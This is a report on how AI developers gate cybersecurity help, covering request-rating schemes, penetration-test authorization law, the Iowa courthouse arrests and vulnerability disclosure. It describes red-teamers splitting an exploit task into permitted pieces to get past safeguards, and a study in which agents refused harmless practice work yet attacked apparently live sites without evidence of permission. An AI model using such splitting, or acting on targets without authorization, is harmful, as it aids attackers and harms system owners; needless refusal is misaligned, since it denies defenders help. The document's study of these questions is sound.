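- Offensive risk is the harm to expect if the user means to attack. It depends on how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely defenders are to notice in time.
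- Technical complexity is the level of expertise in the answer, from a layperson's to that of a specialist with ten or more years of experience.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve the security of the user or the user's organization.
- Expected frequency among legitimate users is how often honest people make similar requests.

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the model would improve an attacker's chances, and risk indicates how much damage a successful attack would do. Benefit and frequency indicate what defenders lose when the model refuses. Complexity also matters for defenders, because an expert answer can help an inexperienced administrator do work that would otherwise need a specialist.

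Because a small number of capable attackers cause a disproportionate share of the harm, Linder and colleagues estimate harm one answer at a time. They add up the benefit across everyone who might ask, so a modest benefit to each defender can become a large total if thousands need the same help.

To develop these dimensions, security specialists wrote sample requests ranging from harmless to plainly malicious. They labeled each one on a trial set of dimensions, ignoring any stated purpose. Then they looked for pairs of requests that had identical labels but that a reasonable policy might treat differently. They used these pairs to add and redefine dimensions until they could find no other obvious pairs.

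Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the result is organized expert opinion, and the experts did not always agree. They found frequency especially subjective because each expert knew mainly the organizations where they had worked. Records of real use would be a better basis for that rating. A developer would also need software to assign all five ratings automatically, which the researchers did not build.

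Still, the ratings capture differences that a list of attack techniques misses. For example, MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attack techniques, has one heading that covers both making a program start when someone logs into a Windows computer and making one start when a certain Cisco network device boots. The experts rated a request for help with the Windows task as less risky, less complex and more common among honest users. Administrators often set up startup programs, and antivirus software would probably catch a malicious one.

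Turning the ratings into decisions requires a policy. Linder and colleagues sketched three, which give different results even for ordinary work. One sample request is for the model to review the settings that direct traffic to a web domain and suggest safer ones. The two looser policies allow it, but the strictest blocks it because the experts rated its offensive risk as medium. The researchers don't recommend any of the three, and say the strictest would certainly block too much.

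### What a preamble can change

Linder and colleagues use an example to argue for ignoring stated intent. They gave three leading models two versions of a request to search a cloud storage account for files that might contain passwords, download them, and erase the last day's activity logs. The versions differed only in their opening words, which were explicitly malicious in one version. All three models refused that version and complied with the other.

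The models handled the plain version badly. The experts rated the request, to collect passwords and then erase the logs, as uncommon in legitimate work and of limited defensive benefit, so there was good reason for a content-based gate to block it.

But the example doesn't justify ignoring everything users say about their purposes. Very few people falsely claim bad intentions, so an admission is strong evidence, and the models were right to act on it. Anyone can claim good intentions, so a sensible rule would let stated intent count against a user but not in the user's favor. A single pair of requests is also too little evidence to show how often models make this mistake.

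### A code scan in four steps

Linder and colleagues illustrate offensive action contribution by starting with a request to scan a private codebase and extending it step by step. The table's right-hand column is an inference from the examples Anthropic published.

| What the user asks for | Contribution to an attack | Probable category under Anthropic's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A scan for syntax errors and unused code imports | None or almost none | Benign use |
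| A scan for common security vulnerabilities | Minimal | Low-risk dual use |
| The same scan, plus an exploit for any vulnerability found | Meaningful | High-risk dual use |
| All of this, plus a search for targets on the internet and attacks on them | Full or near-full automation | High-risk dual use or prohibited use |

The vulnerability scan could show an attacker where to look, but the attacker would still have to do most of the work. Refusing it would also hinder many defenders. The experts rated a very similar request, which also asked the model to fix what it found, as quite common among defenders.

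The decision is much harder when a request also asks for an exploit. The model would then produce a major component of an attack, but a maintainer might need the same exploit to confirm that a reported bug is real or to check that a patch works.

The request in the last step largely shows that the user lacks permission, because nobody can have the consent of owners whose machines the model has yet to find. A company could legitimately run the same search on its own network, but then it could name the addresses that belong to it.

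### Evasion and malware analysis

Defense evasion means keeping an attack from being noticed, for instance by disguising a program from antivirus software. Anthropic prohibits help with it but concedes that defenders regularly use some of these techniques. For example, a red team testing whether a hospital's staff would notice a careful intruder needs to avoid setting off at least some alarms.

In one of the sample requests that Linder and colleagues used, a user assessing an organization's defenses asks for a simulated attack that relies on the operating system's own tools to avoid detection. The experts placed this request at the highest level of technical complexity. A hospital could use the resulting script to find out what its security software misses, but the script could also help a thief copy the hospital's documents.

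In July 2026, Anthropic told users of its Opus and Sonnet models that prohibited activities have "little to no legitimate defensive application". This is a fair description of ransomware but not of evasion. Anthropic's better argument is that evasion can do great harm and appears frequently in real attacks. That is a good reason to refuse strangers help with evasion, but it doesn't make asking for help a sign of bad intent. Anthropic has chosen to prohibit it even though this also denies help to honest testers.

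Anthropic lists malware reverse engineering as benign and says its classifiers are not meant to block it. But in October it warned users without special approval that the classifiers might interrupt their malware analysis.

The benign label seems right in principle, because explaining what a malicious program does helps the hospital's responders much more than the program's author, who already knows. But Anthropic prohibits help with improving or debugging malware, and those requests can look very similar to requests for analysis. An analyst and the program's author might both paste in the program and ask why part of it fails to run on a test machine. Malware also usually arrives as a compiled binary, so analyzing it may look like the flaw-finding that Anthropic blocks.

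Better classifiers could fix some of these mistakes, for example by giving more weight to whether the answer explains the malicious program or repairs it. They could not fix mistakes on evasion requests, because the tester and the thief need the same working script.

### Tasks in harmless-looking pieces

Judging requests one at a time can also fail even when every judgment is correct, because someone can split a large task into parts that each look harmless and combine the results elsewhere. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case in which requests with little offensive content individually could add up to decisive help. They call judgments of single requests "necessary but not sufficient".

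Anthropic reports that the contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model. The other six produced none.

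These results suggest that an attacker could not have gained much, because the testers needed a lot of manual work and Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own. But the results also suggest a weakness in judging requests one by one, since the policy permitted every piece. Blocking such pieces in general would also block a great deal of ordinary programming.

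The obvious remedy is to look at more than one request. Anthropic already uses classifiers that judge whole conversations, and it weighted their training toward long tasks that a model carries out over many steps. But a user can start a new conversation, open a second account or go to another company. To connect these requests, a developer needs to know at least that they came from the same person, so even a gate designed to ignore who is asking needs some information about identity.

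### The ends and the middle

Technical content is a good enough basis for decisions when a request is clearly benign or clearly harmful. A developer can help anyone patch a known flaw or read server logs, because an attacker gains little from the answers, and can refuse all requests to write ransomware, because hardly any defender needs it. Checking users' identities in these cases would add cost and delay for very little extra safety.

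Much of the work that penetration testers and exploit researchers do falls between the two ends. If the hospital's tester and a criminal both ask for a working exploit for the login page, their requests should get the same ratings on all five dimensions, so a rule based only on the request must either allow both or refuse both.

Both main proposals for sorting by content also allow for other evidence. Anthropic considers context for requests in the high-risk category. Linder and colleagues suggest using their five dimensions to set the policy for each level of verification, with more permissive treatment for verified users.

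## Authorization in penetration testing

Professional penetration testers have standard ways of documenting the owner's permission because they sometimes have to prove it to guards or the police. These documents don't always protect testers, and in 2019 two in Iowa were jailed despite carrying a genuine authorization letter.

### What the permission covers

At a hospital, a senior manager such as the head of information security would normally be the one to authorize a test. Testers record the terms of the authorization in the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as "detailed guidelines and constraints" that the parties establish before a test starts.

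*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) provides a template. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, which helps US agencies buy penetration tests, still lists the guide. The table applies the template's main terms to an imaginary hospital.

| Term | Example for the hospital |
|---|---|
| People | Two testers, by name |
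| Targets | The login page and the server behind it, by network address |
| Exclusion list | The system that controls drug pumps |
| Dates and hours | Weeknights from 8 p.m. to 5 a.m. for two weeks |
| Techniques | Testers may exploit flaws but may not change or delete records |
| Source | The addresses of the testers' own machines, so that staff can recognize the test |
| Contacts | Two hospital employees who will answer the phone at night |
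| Data | How testers store patient data they come across, and when they destroy it |
| Signatures | The leader of the test team and a senior hospital manager |

Limits on technique can be exact. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* lets the firm's testers try common passwords across a client's accounts, but only at a rate of one attempt per account per hour.

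The full authorization terms are too long to read to a guard during a test, so Scarfone and colleagues suggest a memo of one or two pages that testers can show to the client's staff. For tests that involve entering buildings, they recommend a signed form with contact details for guards and police. Either document is evidence of permission, but it doesn't give the signer any authority they lacked.

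### From contract to report

Suppose the hospital hires a testing firm. The firm sends a questionnaire about what the hospital wants tested and then discusses the answers by phone. Justin Wynn, a professional tester, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that much of the detail comes from these calls. If a client has ticked a box for lockpicking, for example, the firm asks what the client has in mind. The firm then needs to put the answers in writing so that its testers have a document to show the police.

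Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers whenever a test is intrusive. Before both sides sign, the lawyers may add limits on liability and an agreement that the testers will keep what they learn confidential.

On the first night, the testers attack the login page from the IP addresses they listed. They log every command with its time, tool and target. The log lets the hospital distinguish their work from a real intruder's and protects the testers if someone blames them for a crash. When they get into patient records by entering a fragment of a database command, they call their contact immediately because the flaw is too serious to leave for the final report. If they find traces of a real intruder, they report that too and stop testing the affected systems until the hospital lets them continue.

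The final report describes each flaw and recommends a fix. After the hospital patches the page, the testers can repeat the attack to check that it fails. They then destroy the data they collected, as the rules require.

### "Without authorization" in American and British law

Without permission, the same work is usually a crime. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. It covers nearly every computer on the internet. Penalties reach ten years in prison, and victims can sue.

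In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 for a narrow reading of "exceeds authorized access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had agreed to look up a license plate in a police database for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He used his own valid login but broke a department rule against personal use. A jury convicted him under the Act, and he received 18 months in prison.

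The Court reversed the conviction and held that people exceed their authorized access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Someone who is allowed to open a file does not violate this provision by opening it for a bad reason. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry," meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a given area. The majority warned that the government's reading could make a criminal of an employee who read the news on a work computer.

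The ruling helps people who break a website's or employer's rules of use, but it does much less for penetration testers, whose job is to get past access controls. Testers still need the system owner's consent, and a good motive doesn't replace it. This is a serious problem for researchers who look for flaws without asking first.

The justices left open whether a gate must be technical, such as a password check, or can also be a contract term. Orin Kerr, a law professor who had urged them to count only technical barriers, said the decision "doesn't answer everything", according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. Suppose the hospital gives its tester an account that can open the payroll database, but the rules of engagement exclude payroll. Looking at payroll would breach her contract. It would not violate the Act if only technical barriers count, but it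 may also be a federal crime if contract terms count.

British law is more explicit about who can give permission. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorized if a person neither has the right to control that kind of access nor has consent from someone who does. The basic offense doesn't require anyone to obtain information, so a failed attempt to get in can be a crime. But the offender must know that the access is unauthorized, which should protect a tester whose client mistakenly approved testing on a system it did not control.

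### The Iowa courthouse arrests

The best-known dispute over a tester's permission was about entering a building, so prosecutors used burglary law rather than the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Iowa's state court administration had hired the security company Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings. After midnight on September 11, 2019, Coalfire employees Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm in the Dallas County Courthouse and waited for the police.

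KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that the two men showed the deputies a letter listing state employees and their mobile numbers. The deputies called some of the employees and seemed satisfied. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had the testers arrested. They spent nearly 24 hours in jail before their release on $100,000 bail.

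Leonard had several reasons for doubt. The contract prohibited forcing doors open and tampering with alarms. The testers had used a tool to get through the door, and Leonard said they had also tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One contact on the letter didn't answer the phone, and another said he did not believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. Leonard also insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorize such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

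The written terms mostly supported the testers, allowing them to pose as staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas. Security Current reported that the rules of engagement named three buildings for physical testing and allowed lockpicking. But the client and the testers disagreed about testing after hours. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) summarizes what court officials told state senators that October. The officials said that the contract required their approval for tests outside the hours of 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. and that they knew of no request for it. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, DeMercurio and Wynn (2026) say the client specifically asked them to focus on covert entry after hours.

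Ownership of the courthouse was a bigger problem than the time of the test. The building also held county offices, the sheriff provided its security, and nobody had told the county about the test. Court officials had told Coalfire in 2015 that they did not control the courthouses, but they may not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire had drafted the new contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it.

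The Associated Press (2019) reported that an outside law firm investigated for the courts and found the contract ambiguous. The firm found no deception on either side. It thought the state courts probably had authority to manage security in the areas they oversaw, but could not say whether this authority extended beyond courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

Prosecutors reduced the felony burglary charges to misdemeanor trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The testers sued the county and the sheriff in 2021 (Business Record, *Arrested security testers sue Dallas County, sheriff*, 2021). They settled for $600,000 on January 21, 2026, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). Martin Diaz, their lawyer, called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts, and complained that the courts were legally immune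 from being sued for their part in it.

The settlement doesn't confirm that DeMercurio and Wynn's work was authorized, as they say it does, because a settlement is not a ruling on who could permit the test. They had good reason to think they had permission, and jailing them was a poor way to settle a dispute between two public bodies. But their client may have authorized a test of a building it didn't fully control. The letter was genuine and listed real people, yet the deputies still got conflicting answers when they called.

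The chief justice of Iowa's Supreme Court responded by banning physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers, and requiring a lawyer to review every testing contract. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, said the company would probably insist on telling law enforcement before it tested public bodies. He also said Coalfire had typically treated a request from a client's security chief to test certain network addresses as sufficient permission.

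### Rented servers and wrong turns

As with the Iowa courthouse, more than one party may control what is at a network address. The hospital's login page may run on a cloud company's machine that also serves other customers. The hospital controls its own program and data, while the cloud company controls the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart.

Scarfone and colleagues say that the owner of a third-party network usually has to consent to the test in writing, and that shared machines are a similar situation. Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft have since made this easier by publishing standing rules that let customers test many of their own cloud resources without applying first. The hospital can therefore usually let a tester attack its login program, but not try to break out into the underlying machine, because that would endanger other customers who never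 agreed to the test.

The rules of engagement need to identify the hospital's part of the cloud. The template in RMA Security's *Rules of Engagement* has a line for the client's cloud account numbers as well as its network addresses. The account numbers help because cloud companies reassign addresses, and one on the list may belong to another customer a month later.

Testers can also leave the agreed scope by accident. Suppose the hospital's tester follows a connection from the login server to another machine and finds that it belongs to a billing contractor. Her permission does not cover that machine, even if her purpose is honest. She should stop, record what she did and call her contact. Scarfone and colleagues say testers need specific permission to depart from the rules, normally in writing from the person who signed them. Here the hospital's signature would not be enough, because the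 contractor must also agree.

A human tester might notice the contractor's name on the screen and stop. An AI agent, a model that carries out a many-step task on its own, could follow the same connection overnight with nobody watching. It would need to recognize for itself that it no longer had permission.

### Whether a model can tell

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, argue that AI agents can't reliably verify authorization. Users can forge a letter almost as easily as they can type a claim of permission (although in the student competition described earlier, such claims went with more refusals). They propose that agents examine the target before deciding, and that developers sort targets into three groups:

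- Red targets are government, health care, power grid and transportation systems. Agents should always refuse to attack them.
- Green targets are obvious practice systems, such as contest servers and dummy pages on the user's own machine. Agents should always help with these.
- Yellow targets are everything else, which includes most security work. The decision depends on context.

Jones and colleagues tested eight models on web security tasks connected with red targets. Twenty of the tasks involved planted flaws, and each model attempted each of these tasks five times per setting. The simple setting used bare practice pages. To measure excessive caution, the researchers gave these pages the web addresses of real organizations and counted refusals as mistakes, since the pages were harmless. In the realistic setting, where they wanted agents to refuse, they added their own flawed pages to real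 organizations' websites so that the agent appeared to be working on a live system.

| Model | Refusals, simple setting | Refusals, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

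Most of the models thus refused harmless work but complied with work that looked dangerous. Even the refusals in the realistic setting were rarely well founded. Jones and colleagues wanted an agent to inspect the target, infer that it was a live system, and refuse for that reason, but this happened in only 18 of the 800 runs. The models generally relied on how the request described the job and paid little attention to what they found at the target.

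In nine further tasks, the models had to plan a test of a feature on a real website but not attack it. GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time, Nemotron Super 120B 4%, and the others never. When shown what they had seen on first visiting these sites, the models identified them as real in 44% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. Recognizing that a site was real therefore did not usually stop the models from planning the test.

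Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so its refusal rates are not a guide to how often models refuse in late 2026. The instructions also differed between the two settings, so the realism of the target may explain only part of the drop in refusals.

The red list is harder to defend. An agent following it would refuse to test the hospital's login page even for a tester with a valid contract, yet hospitals and power companies badly need this kind of testing. The count of 18 includes every attempt on a red target as a failure, even if the owner might have agreed. Jones and colleagues offer the list as a starting point for discussion. Their more troubling result is that the agents went ahead without any evidence of permission beyond the request itself.

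Examining the target would sometimes help. If a user describes a site as his own practice page and the agent finds a hospital's patient portal, the agent has a good reason to stop. But learning who owns a site doesn't reveal whether the owner has agreed to a test.

### Permission that software can check

A developer could ask for evidence of authorization that is harder to fake than a typed claim or a scanned letter. The basic technology exists, but using it as a general way to authorize AI security work is still mostly a proposal.

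Before a certificate authority vouches for a website's identity, it typically has the applicant prove control of the domain by placing a code on the site or in the domain's public records. An AI developer could likewise give the hospital's tester a code and wait for it to appear on the hospital's site before letting its model help attack the login page. This would stop most strangers, but not a criminal who had already taken over the site or a junior web designer who could post the code but had no authority to approve a test. It would also prove little about who owns the machines behind the address.

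A signed scope file would be a digital version of the rules of engagement. The hospital's security chief would use a cryptographic key to sign a list of addresses, exclusions, dates and techniques, and the model would check each task against it. Digital signatures are an old and reliable technology, and they would largely prevent forgery. But developers have no common format that they accept, and no way to confirm whose key it is. Software could easily apply a limit like Praetorian's one password attempt per hour, but an instruction to avoid disturbing patient care would still require judgment. A signature also would not have helped in Iowa, where the question was whether the client had the authority to sign.

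The testing environment can also enforce limits. This remedy is the closest to ordinary practice, since network administrators already use firewalls to restrict which addresses a machine can reach. A testing firm could run its agent on such a machine and have the firewall block everything outside the agreed scope. The agent could not then connect to the billing contractor's server, even if it misclassified the server as in scope.

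A firewall that limits an AI agent to a list of authorized targets works well against accidents but poorly against lies, because a criminal who configures his own firewall can add a hospital to the list. To prevent this, the developer, or someone it trusts, would have to run the environment and check the list. Even then, the limits would apply only to what the agent does inside the environment, not to any exploit the user copies out.

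All of these checks also require a particular system with an identifiable owner, and much security research has neither. A researcher who looks for flaws in a copy of the hospital's login software on her own laptop is not entering anyone else's computer, so there is no system owner whose signature she could supply.

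## Good faith and vulnerability disclosure

Neither the researcher with her own copy of the hospital's login software nor the patient who notices that the live page misbehaves has a client to vouch for them. Good faith separates them from criminals, and the best evidence of it is what people do after they find a flaw. Security workers have argued for more than thirty years about what that should be.

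### From mailing lists to deadlines

In the early 1990s, software vendors often didn't reply to researchers who reported flaws privately. They had little reason to hurry while nobody else knew. Some researchers responded with full disclosure, publishing all the details at once, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. This embarrassed vendors into acting and let administrators protect themselves, but it also gave attackers the details on the same day. Vendors preferred to control the timing, and in 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called full disclosure "information anarchy".

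Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline, so the vendor has time to fix the flaw but can't keep it secret indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearinghouse for such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for unknown flaws in widely used software since 2014, made 90 days the best-known deadline.

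Deadlines also caused disputes. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) recounts that Google's Project Zero published flaws Apple and Microsoft had not yet fixed, then added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch on the way. By 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws the team reported within 90 days, according to Google figures in Security Magazine. The deadline probably contributed to that rate, although few vendors would ignore a vulnerability report from Google even without one.

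### A report from start to finish

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, last revised in 2018, describes how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work inside the company. For the login software, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The vendor publishes a contact address and a disclosure policy before anyone reports anything.
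2. The researcher sends a description of the missing check, the versions she tested and the steps to reproduce the problem.
3. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms that the flaw is real and works out which products have it.
4. The vendor writes and tests a fix, and keeps the researcher informed.
5. The vendor releases the fix with an advisory that tells hospitals what to install, then watches for problems with it.

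If a vendor doesn't answer a vulnerability report, or if many companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center can step in. ISO/IEC 29147 sets no universal disclosure deadline, so researchers choose their own.

Google Project Zero changed its disclosure deadline on November 13, 2026. Under its *90+30 policy*, which had applied since 2021, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and the team published the vulnerability's details 30 days after the patch came out. A patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. Under the new rule, which Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), the team publishes on day 90 whether or not the vendor has fixed the vulnerability. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

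Silvanovich's main reason for shorter deadlines is that AI models help attackers find the same flaws sooner. The models also help attackers work backward from a patch to the flaw it repairs, so quickly that keeping the details secret for 30 days after a patch no longer protects anyone. The schedule shortens deadlines gradually because vendors told the team that very short ones could lead them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones, or to stop trying to meet deadlines at all.

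### The Justice Department's definition

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The definition in the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* concerns people who access a computer, and it sets three conditions:

- They must do so "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw. Someone who also copies a rival's price list fails this condition, even if she reports the flaw.
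- They must work in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". Because the wording concerns how they plan the work, an unexpected crash need not disqualify a careful researcher.
- They must use what they learn "primarily" to make that class of devices or services, or its users, safer. "Primarily" seems to leave room for a conference talk or a reward.

The patient who finds the fault in the hospital's login page could probably meet all three conditions if she confirmed it with one attempt, stopped at the first record and told the hospital. She would fail the second if she downloaded ten thousand records as proof. Threatening to publish them unless the hospital paid would be extortion, the department's example of bad faith.

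Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the person's conduct was, and was intended to be, good-faith research. Prosecutors therefore apply the definition of good-faith research after the conduct has taken place. They must also consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the Act.

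The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors and doesn't make the conduct lawful. It has no effect on civil claims, as Mondaq notes, so the hospital could still sue the patient. State prosecutors can still apply their states' hacking laws, and a later administration can withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

### Safe harbors and their limits

Companies can make their own promise in a safe-harbor clause. The clause typically says that the company will treat research under its disclosure policy or bug bounty rules as authorized, and that it won't sue or call the police over an honest mistake. If the hospital published such a clause, the patient would have the permission she lacked, as long as she followed the rules.

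A company can make this promise only for its own systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes anything that a service provider or contractor owns or runs, "even where under an Anthropic domain". A researcher who follows a link can therefore leave the covered systems without noticing, because the domain may stay the same. An American company's promise also cannot bind German prosecutors if the researcher or the server is in Germany.

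For an AI developer, a safe harbor is easier to use than a general standard of good faith because it exists before the work starts. Many organizations put a file called security.txt on their websites, with a contact for reports and often a link to their disclosure policy. A model could read the policy and check whether it covers the system the researcher wants to test. But most organizations have never published a safe harbor, and researchers can hardly limit themselves to the ones that have.

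### Protection by statute

A few countries have written protection for researchers into law. In December 2025 Portugal amended its cybercrime law to exempt from punishment some acts that would otherwise count as illegal access. To qualify, a researcher must aim only to find flaws she didn't create and to improve security by disclosing them. She may not seek financial gain beyond her normal professional pay. She must do no more than the work requires, which rules out phishing, installing malware and knocking services offline. She must also promptly report the flaw to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authorities and, within ten days of the fix, delete any data she obtained. Belgium has had a comparable scheme since 2023.

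Portugal's law gives a researcher more certainty than the American policy because a court has to apply it. But the law protects her only if she meets certain conditions after accessing the system, such as reporting the flaw and deleting the data.

Germany has discussed similar changes for years. The country's main association of computer scientists was still calling for them in August 2026, in the white paper *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026).

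The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defense for research in the public interest, and a promised reform is unfinished. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating a defense for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", according to the CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that lobbies for the change. In February 2026 members of Parliament withdrew two amendments on the subject after assurances from ministers. One of them, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), would only have required the government to review whether a defense was necessary.

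In May 2026 the government then announced plans for a National Security Bill that would include reform of the Act. Supporters told Computer Weekly that under the current law British researchers risk prosecution when they use AI agents to search for flaws at scale, while attackers face no such obstacle. Critics in The Mainstream's *UK cybercrime law reform proposals face criticism from security experts* warned that the planned defense might protect only a very small share of researchers. The defense may also take time to arrive. In July a senior police officer said that another part of the reform, a set of orders restricting suspected hackers, was due in late 2027 or early 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*).

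### Judging good faith in advance

The American policy and the Portuguese law work because someone can review what the researcher did, but an AI developer must decide whether to help before the researcher has done most of it.

| Part of good faith | What would show it | When the evidence appears |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Past conduct, notes, messages | Some before the work, most of it later |
| Avoiding harm | Commands sent, data opened or copied | During the work |
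| Use of the results | A report to the vendor, or a sale | Days or months after the work |

The developer of a hosted model can stop an agent that starts copying patient records, but can't see what the researcher does with the results elsewhere.

Suppose the researcher with the laptop has ten years of careful reports behind her. A developer approves her, and its model helps her find a flaw in her own copy of the login software and write an exploit. She has broken into nothing. Then she sells the exploit to a broker who supplies government hackers, and the vendor never hears about it. The sale may well be legal too, depending on the buyer and the export rules. Until the sale, her work looked exactly like that of a colleague who reported the flaw, so no check at the start could have told the two apart.

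A ban on selling vulnerabilities would be too broad, because some buyers, such as the Zero Day Initiative, pay for flaws and report them to the manufacturers. The rule should depend on whether the sale gets the flaw fixed. The threat of losing access may not deter someone with a valuable exploit, since the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for ways to break into iPhones.

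Newcomers present the opposite problem, because a student looking for her first real flaw has no past reports to show. If the developer requires a record, it shuts out beginners, whom the profession needs, but if it presumes good faith, it admits any criminal with a new account.

The developer could start a researcher on work that would do little damage if she turned out to be dishonest, such as practice systems and source code review, and extend her access as vendors confirm her reports. This seems fair, but it would encourage researchers to send more reports when maintainers are already struggling with the number they receive, so the developer would need to count only confirmed flaws.

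### Maintainers and the flood of reports

Maintainers are the people who look after a piece of software, and in open-source projects many are volunteers. At first, AI mostly added false reports to their workload. The project behind curl, a widely used data transfer program, stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026 after receiving too many machine-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Anthropic closes such reports when they are submitted to its own bounty program, and it requires a working proof of concept with every submission. That requirement is reasonable, but an unverified researcher may have trouble meeting it with Fable 5, whose classifiers block exploit writing.

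By late 2026 the larger problem was the number of accurate reports. Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, according to Silvanovich. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws its models find in open-source software listed 5,087 reports to 680 projects by November 2. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629, about one in eight of the total.

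That ratio makes maintainers look slower than they are. Many reports were probably recent, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, so some may be wrong. Outside firms examined 6,376 other findings and judged 94.2% to be real, but "real" includes bugs that a maintainer may reasonably decide not to fix. Even so, people can't check and repair flaws as fast as models find them. Anthropic has the same difficulty. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that the firms confirmed had reached maintainers through that process, which the company blames on limited capacity.

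Commercial vendors have more staff, but few are ready for a 30-day limit. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, updated on November 3, lists 57 resolved reports from 2026. Vendors resolved 54 of them within 90 days, 36 within 60, and only 19 within 30. Six more reports had passed the deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

### What AI developers do with the flaws they find

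AI developers now face the question that researchers argued over in the 1990s. Anthropic explained its answer in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), and its new deadlines apply to flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. OpenAI gave its answer in *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | No fixed limit |
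| Extra wait for full details after a patch | None | Usually 30 days | Usually publishes only with the vendor's consent |
| Extensions | Rare, for example for hardware | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress; longer for some hard cases | Case by case |

Anthropic and Project Zero both think a 90-day disclosure deadline is now too long, because if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too. They disagree about how soon to publish full details after a patch. Anthropic wants to give users time to install the fix first, while Project Zero thinks attackers will work the details out from the patch at once. Project Zero's view is more convincing about skilled attackers with good models, but a published explanation still saves other attackers effort, so a short delay may help.

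Both companies will publish some flaws that nobody has fixed, and overworked volunteers will have the most trouble keeping up with the reports. To reduce the load, Anthropic says it includes a candidate patch where it can and agrees on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large batch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* limits the company's own searches of closed-source software to cases where it has authorization.

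OpenAI's approach is easier on maintainers but gives a slow vendor less reason to hurry. OpenAI still reserves the right to publish if a vendor hasn't acted with appropriate diligence.

A deadline also works only if the finder keeps to it. In mid-2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings on Anthropic's list that were still unpublished after their 90-day deadlines. In November Anthropic acknowledged overdue reports of high and critical severity and gave the affected maintainers another 30 days. There may have been good reasons to wait in each case, but a developer that wants its users to meet disclosure deadlines should expect them to notice when it misses its own.

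### Attaching duties to access

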